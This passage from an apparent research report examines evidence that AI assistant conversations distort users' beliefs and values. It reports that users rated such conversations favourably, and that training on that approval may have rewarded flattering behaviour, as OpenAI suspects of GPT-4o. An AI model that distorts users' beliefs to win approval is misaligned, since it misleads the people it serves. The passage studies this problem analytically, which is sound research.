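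The evidence for preferences is even weaker. Asking an assistant for a moral verdict is a risky pattern, but it doesn't show that the person's values changed. The lack of detected cases isn't reassuring either, because people rarely announce in a chat that a preference has changed, and the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. Shopping poses a similar difficulty because the buyer may make the final decision somewhere else. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examines what a transcript can establish about a recommendation, the buyer's reaction and that decision.

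Users' ratings aren't a reliable way to identify the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with at least a moderate potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, and these signs often included regret. Approval is therefore least informative when users haven't noticed the distortion, and training on it could reward the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o.

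The share of rated conversations with these warning signs rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have contributed, but the mix of people who give ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Anthropic could separate these explanations by randomly assigning users to an older or newer model during the same weeks. It would also have to survey those users outside the chat to learn whether either model changed what they want.
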